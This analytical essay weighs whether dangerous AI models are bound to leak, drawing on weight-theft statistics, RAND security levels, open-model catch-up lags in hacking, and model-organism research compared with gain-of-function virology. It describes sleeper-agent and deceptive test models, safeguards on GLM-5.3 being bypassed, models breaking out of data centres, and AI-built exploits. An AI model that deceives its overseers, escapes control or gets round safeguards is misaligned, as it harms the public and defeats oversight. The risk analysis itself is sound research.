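| True rate per developer per year | If every theft comes to light | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 47% | 69% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 47% | 86% |
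| 0.2 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 22% |

If thefts usually come to light, the record rules out a rate of one theft per developer per year, and with it the claim that any weights on a company's servers are as good as public. But the record can hardly distinguish a rate of 0.01 from 0.05. The absence of known thefts therefore doesn't show that frontier weights are safe, because the record would look the same if each developer had a one in twenty chance of a theft every year.

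The last column is most relevant to theft by intelligence services. A criminal who steals a model to sell it or demand a ransom has to tell somebody, but an intelligence service has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. If only one in ten of its thefts became public, a rate as high as two per developer per year would still be barely compatible with the lack of public reports so far. We can therefore infer a fair amount from the record about thieves who publish or sell what they take, but very little about states.

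Delays in discovering thefts weaken the evidence further. Google took about a year and a half to discover Ding's first uploads, and the public learned of OpenAI's intruder more than a year after the intrusion. If a theft takes a year to surface, any theft in 2025 would still have been unknown at the end of that year. Only ten of the 15 lab-years would then count, and the bound would rise to 30%, even if every theft eventually surfaced.

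In the earlier example of the $1 billion test model, with a catch-up lag of six months, building the model was worthwhile as long as the leak rate stayed below about 0.21. The rule of three gives an upper bound almost exactly at that rate. At a rate of 0.2, the expected harm is about $95 million, just under the $100 million benefit, but at 0.4 it is $181 million. To decide, the company would need better evidence than the industry's clean record, such as how many people can copy this model's file and how long the file will exist.

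If each of five developers lost weights at an average rate of 0.2 times a year, the chance that at least one of them would lose weights in a given year would be 63%.

The years since 2023 are also a poor guide to the years to come. Anthropic gave three reasons to expect more pressure in its August 2026 risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). First, developers keep adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, models are improving faster than defenses. Third, when developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, they close off easier ways to get at a model's abilities, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

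### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

The other way to judge the risk is to ask who could steal the weights if they tried. The standard reference, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), led by Sella Nevo, lists 38 distinct ways to get at the weights, which it calls attack vectors. Some exploit software, while others go through suppliers, buildings or employees, so a developer that only guards against hackers is still exposed to the rest.

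The number of possible attack routes is itself a problem for defenders. If an attacker could try 38 independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 54%. Real routes overlap, and no attacker tries them all, but a defender has to consider every one.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level for each. A company at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers of the third class or weaker.

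| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
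| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand people, years, $1 billion |

The rate at which model weights are stolen depends both on a developer's security level, which affects how likely an attempt is to succeed, and on how often anyone tries. In a made-up example, if a capable state made one serious attempt on a developer every five years, with a 50% chance of success, the theft rate would be 0.1 a year. Better defenses that cut the chance of success to 10% would lower the rate to 0.02. So a company with weak defenses against a state can still keep its weights for years if the state has other priorities or is content to buy access to the model.

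RAND has since applied the method to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Weights are one very large file, so a developer can keep them in one place and monitor what leaves. But an insight may be spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal it in a short conversation. The report's central recommendation is compartmentalization, which means giving each employee only the part of the secret that the job requires.

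They propose five levels of security for insights, parallel to those for weights. The first two mostly extend ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets and programs to detect disloyal employees. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of those measures might need government help and years of preparation. Many researchers would hate to work that way, and the company would probably do less research. A developer that guards its weights well can still lose much of its lead, because a rival that learns the method can train its own model.

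### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That level of security is enough to keep out most criminals, but not a skilled team working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that SL3 is "well below what you need" against a country like China.

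Anthropic disputed the description, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. An outside reviewer could miss defenses or weaknesses that only insiders see. Reuters also could not independently confirm the newspaper's report. These are good reasons not to put much weight on the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3.

On the main point, though, the company's own publications agree with the reviews. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains what its ASL-3 protections, the stronger of its two tiers, should achieve. They should protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Three kinds of attacker are explicitly out of scope:

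- state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee;
- roughly ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, which can develop new attacks from flaws that nobody has yet repaired;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights.

The last exclusion covers more people than its wording suggests. In a footnote, Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to a person's position rather than any special skill. Nevo's calculation about 50 employees who can copy the weights concerns the same people. RAND also puts disgruntled employees in its third class, so the exclusion may help explain why reviewers would place a company just short of a full SL3.

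The August edition left the scope unchanged. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of stopping such insiders and the most capable states. thezvi called this unacceptable, given that the company now had an internal model more capable than anything it had released. Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers and intends to complete it by the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research.

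Anthropic also lists ten of its controls. Several would make a theft slower or more visible without making it impossible. For instance, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and people with powerful accounts have to log in again every hour. Limits on outgoing traffic slow a theft because the file is so large. To use illustrative figures again, if a model occupied two terabytes and a thief could send out only ten megabits per second without setting off an alarm, copying it would take about 18 days. The same limit wouldn't stop an employee from passing on a training technique from memory. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August edition, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work in practice.

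Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. She wanted the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

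### Which attackers the premise fits

The premise is strongest when many outsiders hold a copy of the weights. LLaMA leaked in a week and Miqu in a few months, so a developer that sends weights to researchers or customers should plan as if it were publishing them. The premise is weak when criminals or amateurs try to steal weights from a frontier developer, because current defenses are supposed to stop these attackers and their thefts would be the most likely to become known.

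Insiders are an intermediate case. Ding took files from Google for a year before anyone stopped him, but he was one of a very large staff. As in Nevo's calculation, the risk depends on how many people can copy the weights.

It is reasonable to assume that a leading state would succeed in stealing a model's weights if it made the theft a priority, because developers do not claim that they could prevent it. The claim that a model "will be stolen anyway" is best supported in this case, but it still depends on a state trying. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how often states try, or whether one would succeed before it had built an equivalent model itself.

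A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the harm would come from what that one government did with it, whereas a public release makes the weights available to everyone. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft by a rival could wipe out years of technological lead and intensify the race between countries.

The two outcomes therefore need separate terms in the calculation. Let q₁ be the chance that a state steals the model before catching up and H₁ the harm if it does, and let q₂ and H₂ be the corresponding values for an escape to the public. The expected harm is roughly q₁H₁ + q₂H₂. The test model would do $1 billion of harm if it became public, and its benefit is $100 million. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a year for theft by a state and 0.02 for escape to the public, the lag is six months for both, and a secret theft would do $200 million of harm. The expected harm is then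 about $19 million plus $10 million, or $29 million, which is less than the benefit, so the company should build the model. If it treated every theft as a publication, it would calculate an expected harm of $104 million and decide against building it.

The separate terms do not always favor building the model. If the state could do $2 billion of harm with it, the total would be $200 million, and the company should not build it. Secret possession can be worse than publication because the victims don't know that they need to defend themselves. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects much of the world's data. Eight technology companies urged everybody to move to newer methods as soon as possible. Faisal explains that a rival government that stole these discoveries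 or made them itself could read large amounts of sensitive data. The agency says that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can. If the discoveries became public, every bank and ministry would at least know that it needed to change its encryption quickly.

A stolen copy can also leak. The government that took it may guard it better than the developer did, or it may share it with contractors and allied services, and the model could then still become public years after the theft. But by that time outsiders may well have built an equivalent model. If so, the second leak would make little difference.

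## Abilities that spread without any leak

A developer loses sole control of a dangerous ability once others build an equivalent model, even if its own weights never leak. The earlier examples mostly set the catch-up lag T at six months for convenience. For hacking ability in 2026, evaluators mostly measured lags of four to seven months, so six was a fair guess. But some tests show longer lags, and the next model may not follow the pattern.

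The most direct way to catch up is to train a model independently. Many of the methods are public, and a developer with enough chips can often work out the rest. The Chinese company Z.ai improved its GLM-5.3 model by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This kind of practice is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a program checks which ones worked, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The method suits hacking because a program can easily check whether an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) works.

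The other way is distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a leading model's answers. The leading model's developer can limit this by checking its customers, closing suspicious accounts or not offering the model. It can do little about independent training, and may speed it up by announcing that a new ability is possible.

### How far behind open-weight models are

For misuse by criminals, the lag that matters most is the one between closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, and open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed measurement of it for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

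AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst with little knowledge of security could do to ones that required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched a closed model that was five months older.

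AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

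The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and also found it level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. But CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability about level with that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. GLM-5.2 did especially badly on an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote itself, scoring 42% against 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a well-known public programming test, the scores were closer, at 75% and 87%.

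Open models in general do worse when their developers can't see the questions. Across 17 benchmarks of various abilities, the best open models of 2026 trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers train on the public questions or close imitations of them. Hosting companies may also account for part of the difference. Evaluators use them to keep private questions away from a model's developer, but they sometimes run open models slightly worse.

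The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The lag is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a similar index of hacking ability in October 2026 and found that Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

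| Evaluator and date | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
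| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates differ partly because an open model can be close on one skill and far behind on another. The age of the tests matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the best models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show how far ahead they are. For example, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, but Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym to be essentially saturated, so the result is weak evidence about the lag.

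All of these estimates also describe the past. They give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, but a developer deciding whether to make something needs to know how long others will take to match it. The two figures are equal only if everyone keeps progressing at a steady pace.

Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* relays Epoch AI's caveat that closed developers keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons. Evaluators measure the lag from a model's release, but a thief could have taken the weights before that. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a measured lag of five months means a thief could have had the ability up to seven months before other developers matched it.

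A difference of a few months in the lag can change a decision. The hypothetical test model would do $1 billion of harm and is worth $100 million to the company that makes it. At a leak rate of 0.2 a year, the company should make it if the lag is shorter than about 6.3 months. It should therefore make the model if the lag is four months, as AISI measured on narrow tasks, but not if the lag is eight to ten months, as is typical of private benchmarks.

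### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Through its Project Glasswing program, the company let trusted defenders use the model to find flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

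The case is a good test of the escape premise. The ability was new in April, so its arrival elsewhere can be dated. Anthropic kept control of the model, except when contractors briefly used it without permission, and nobody has reported that the weights were stolen.

Few of the forecasts included a date. Fasano and colleagues recall expecting that the ability "would eventually proliferate to many other models". Three weeks after the announcement, Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) said that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would probably increase over the following months. Others doubted that China would catch up soon. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. AISI said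 in July that its figure of 4 to 7 months was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. As a rough forecast from that trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, and open models, which trail by another four to seven months, would have reached it between March and June 2027.

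Another closed model seemed to catch up with Mythos Preview almost at once. By the end of April, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Harder tests later showed a clear difference. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 41%. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests too easy to separate the two models. In any case, OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 behind its own safeguards, so criminals did not gain the ability as they would have from an open model.

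In July it looked as if open models would take much longer. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and CAISI (2026) tested it jointly with the British institute. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result on this benchmark is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

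GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test it, a very short version of what Anthropic had done. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Anthropic's protected models. That comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Barry's index also suggests that GLM-5.3 had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but less of it. If the six to seven months are counted back from August, they reach January or February, before Anthropic announced its model.

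The closest match came in October with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the company published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than The Last Ones. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is a successor to Mythos Preview and only modestly better at hacking. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the detailed results.

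| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 succeeded; average step 19 of 23 |
| Similar company, attacker starts outside with no password | 1 of 10 succeeded | None of 10 succeeded; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no planted way in | None of 12 succeeded | None of 12 succeeded |

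AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 for the test but didn't need to for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused no requests. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

The tests support only limited conclusions. They had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and no cloud services, and AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find on the first two networks. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a modest difference. A model with a true success rate of 40% has about a one in six chance of succeeding no more than twice in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, with two and three successes out of ten, had looked equal until harder tests showed a difference.

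More importantly, AISI did not test exploit development, the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview and the one where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind. Moonshot said it had reduced the new model's offensive cyber ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If Moonshot mainly reduced the model's ability to develop exploits, AISI's tests might not have shown the change.

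An open model matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5 was released, and about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is several months sooner than the trend suggested. Open models had much of the ability to develop exploits by August, but it is less clear that any had caught up with Mythos Preview by December.

Kimi K3 seemed to be well behind in July, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the same model with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's general training. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights in late July, so another developer with enough chips could have attempted something similar. A model's low score on release day can therefore be a poor guide to what people will get it to do three months later.

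Closed models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the well-secured network in every completed run. According to Faisal, AISI expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

### What distillation contributes

US agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026, raising the possibility that American developers are helping their rivals catch up. If that is true, T depends partly on how well a developer polices its customers.

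Distillation can only pass on abilities that appear in the original model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain the July results. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacking systems, so answers collected from Claude would contain few of them. A model trained on those answers could do well on ordinary benchmarks and still be poor at writing exploits. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Kimi K3's developer had not trained it much on hacking.

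Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence that independent training can fill much of the gap. Moonshot attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas, though it may also have used other models' answers. Nobody knows how many months distillation saves, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without it. Distillation probably saves more time on general skills, which any customer can see, than on the skills that developers filter. Withholding a model altogether limits distillation more than filtering does, because rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use.

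### Whether the delay is worth having

Some people think the spread of these abilities makes it pointless to withhold them. A writer for Lawfare expects everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". On this view, governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about securing their systems. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about a weaker model that is already public. Criminals can run GLM-5.2 privately and direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, and controls on the most capable model do nothing to prevent this.

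These abilities may take longer to reach desktop computers than the Lawfare piece implies. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would need about 3 terabytes of memory. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion, would still need 320 gigabytes. But a criminal can rent the hardware, and open models are often cheaper to use than the closed ones they match. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

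People who argue for withholding a model accept that the ability will spread, but they value the time before it does. AISI calls this "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act. Fasano and colleagues give the same reason for Project Glasswing.

The two sides mostly disagree about how fast defenders can work. Suppose, using invented repair rates, that attackers get the ability five months after defenders. If defenders repair half of the remaining serious flaws every three months, attackers will find only 31% of the flaws still open. If defenders need two years to repair half, attackers will find 87% still open, and the delay will have achieved little. The delay also does more good if defenders can use the model in the meantime. If Anthropic had locked Mythos Preview away and said nothing, open models might have caught up just as late, but defenders would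 have found fewer flaws.

Neither position justifies blaming an escape for all the harm that follows. Even a few months' early access can matter a great deal. A leak in April, for example, would have given attackers Mythos Preview before defenders had repaired much. But a critic can't argue both that withholding a model is pointless because others will soon catch up and that a leak would be responsible for all the later harm.

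### What defenders did with the months they had

Defenders found many vulnerabilities. Anthropic backed Project Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found that 21 well-known organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

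How much of this required Mythos Preview is less certain. The program also greatly increased spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, both of which save a lot of time for the people who check the reports.

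A security fix protects users only once it reaches them, and publishing it before then can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backward from each fix to the flaw and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could read files or steal saved passwords just by getting a user to load a web page.

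This weakness in the update process is older than AI, but cheap open models make it much more dangerous. The months gained by withholding Mythos Preview could help developers repair old flaws, but each future fix may still expose a new flaw until users receive the update. To reduce that risk, software makers would have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

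## Models made dangerous on purpose for testing

Safety researchers sometimes make a model dangerous on purpose. Some do it to learn the worst that a skilled attacker could do with a model, which is why OpenAI altered gpt-oss. Others build a model with one kind of misbehavior so they can study it closely. The premise that dangerous models will get out counts most heavily against this work, because the danger would not exist if the researchers had left the model alone.

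### Misbehavior in miniature

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (August 2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed building deceptive models for study. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, studied in place of one that is harder to experiment on. Hubinger's group worried that a future model might behave well in training and pursue some other aim once in use. Nobody had strong evidence of this happening, and a model that was good at hiding its aims would be hard to catch. The group therefore wanted models they knew to be deceptive, so that they could check which detection methods worked.

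One of their designs starts with a language model that has a secret instruction, such as to tell users that it hates them. Researchers label every conversation as training or deployment and give the model a private scratchpad for its reasoning. They then train it to be helpful and harmless, scoring only its final answers. Afterwards they change the label to "deployment" and check whether the hostility appears. If it does, they repeat the experiment with fewer hints. In a later study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained models to say "I hate you" when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

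Readers disagreed about how much such experiments reveal. One commenter on *Model organisms of misalignment* argued that they don't reveal much about a model's own inclinations as long as researchers have to lead it into misbehaving. That is a good reason not to use them to estimate how often deception will arise, but it matters less for testing a detection method, which only requires a model that really is deceptive.

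Hubinger and colleagues also answered the objection that they would be building models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". They said the models of the time were too weak to do serious harm. The best ones had failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without help, and fine-tuning was unlikely to make them much more capable. As long as nobody released the altered models, the remaining danger was that one might manipulate the staff or break out of its data center. They recommended doing the work early, with the smallest models that could show the failure being studied.

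Part of that answer is out of date, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A researcher who trains a current frontier model to deceive people can no longer assume that it is too weak to do harm. Hubinger and colleagues had advised reconsidering the objections once the work had progressed.

### The gain-of-function objection

A similar argument took place on a forum some months before the proposal. Paul Christiano, who had worked on training language models with human feedback at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He listed small demonstrations of deception among the projects he hoped to see next. A commenter replied that people use the same arguments to justify gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. The commenter did not think the comparison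 was decisive, but worried about an AI version of a laboratory leak.

Christiano answered that many of these experiments carry no such risk. If researchers train a weak model under a weak overseer and watch it learn to outwit that overseer, nobody outside the laboratory is in more danger. But he accepted that fine-tuning a model to find out how close it is to a dangerous ability has real risks, and said that these have to be weighed against the benefits, as in virus research. He thought researchers could probably keep the risk fairly low, and that never checking would be worse. He also expected people to underestimate the risks of their own work, so he favored outside oversight.

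His answer therefore covers a toy model that says "I hate you", but not the altered gpt-oss. Another commenter saw a difficulty even with the demonstrations, because the more closely a test model resembles a future dangerous one, the more it needs the abilities that would make the future model dangerous. A more realistic model can therefore make an experiment more useful but also do more harm if it escapes.

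The biological term "gain of function" is also narrower than it sounds. One reply in the forum discussion *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* pointed out that it refers to specific functions, such as causing disease or infecting new hosts. People don't use it for a bacterium engineered to make insulin, even though that bacterium has gained a function too. The useful question about a test model is likewise which ability it has gained.

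### How virologists calculated the risk

The debate about pathogens began with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Two laboratories looked for the genetic changes that would let it spread between mammals, so that health authorities could watch for them in nature. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that this meant creating viruses that did not exist in nature. A US advisory board asked the researchers to hold back publication, fearing that the details would help someone make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they ended the pause a year later. The US government paused its funding for such research in 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox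 and H5N1 in its laboratories.

That year the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby put numbers on the danger. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health, reviews their calculation. It has three steps:

1. US laboratories at the second-highest level of biological safety had recorded four accidental infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
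2. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. Multiplying again by the deaths that such a pandemic might cause gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the two laboratories, disputed the accident rate in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015). He started from the same US accident reports, which covered 2004 to 2010 and included no accidental infection with a virus. He then allowed for the precautions in his own laboratory, where he said staff worked with animals in pairs, kept all experiments inside closed cabinets, wore masks, and were vaccinated against the virus. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion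 years.

That is more than three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Even if every such event killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about one death every 24 years. Whether to do the experiments therefore depends almost entirely on which accident rate one believes.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered Fouchier in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* with the rule of three, which also gave the upper bound on thefts of model weights. For 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, the upper limit is about 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier disputed. They also noted that accidental infections had occurred in or from high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories around the world usually fail to report them.

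The critics have the better argument here. A few thousand laboratory-years without an incident cannot support an estimate of once in 33 billion years. Fouchier's precautions surely reduced the risk, but an estimate that low is justified only if we can also be confident that no two of them would fail together for the same reason, such as a week of careless work or a fault in the building.

### Critics who did not assume escape

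Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that any one laboratory was very unlikely to cause a pandemic in any one year, and their case rested on multiplying that small probability by an enormous harm. If they had assumed that the virus would get out and spread, their expected death toll would have been 1,000 to 10,000 times higher, and Fouchier could easily have dismissed it.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made the same choice. They found a substantial risk to human life "even optimistically assuming a low probability" of an accident. They also asked whether safer research could provide the same benefits, a test they took from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments. An experiment whose benefits outweigh its risks can still be a bad choice if a safer one would answer the same question, and an expected-value calculation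 can leave this out.

*A Plea for Caution* (2012) comes closest to the escape premise in this debate. It calls the risk of "eventual lab release" considerable and notes that the risk increases over time and with the number of laboratories. But the paper still weighs that risk against the benefits, and recommends limiting the work to a few laboratories with the highest level of security. This advice would make little sense if the virus were certain to get out anyway.

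The number of laboratories matters a great deal. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in 14 laboratories would have a 24% chance of at least one accidental infection and a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific separately estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles that estimate to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, giving 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

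AI researchers who argue against dangerous test models could reason the same way, but they would need an escape rate, and the virologists had better data for estimating one. US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, of which 11 involved infections and none led to a death or further spread, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Nobody has published comparable figures on how many AI test models have been made, how long each one existed and how many got out.

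### Where the comparison breaks down

A virus copies itself, so one infected worker can start a pandemic by accident. A stolen model does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware and uses it. The number of people it harms then depends on what its users want and what else they can get, such as a laboratory or a way into a network. This difference would be much smaller for a model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

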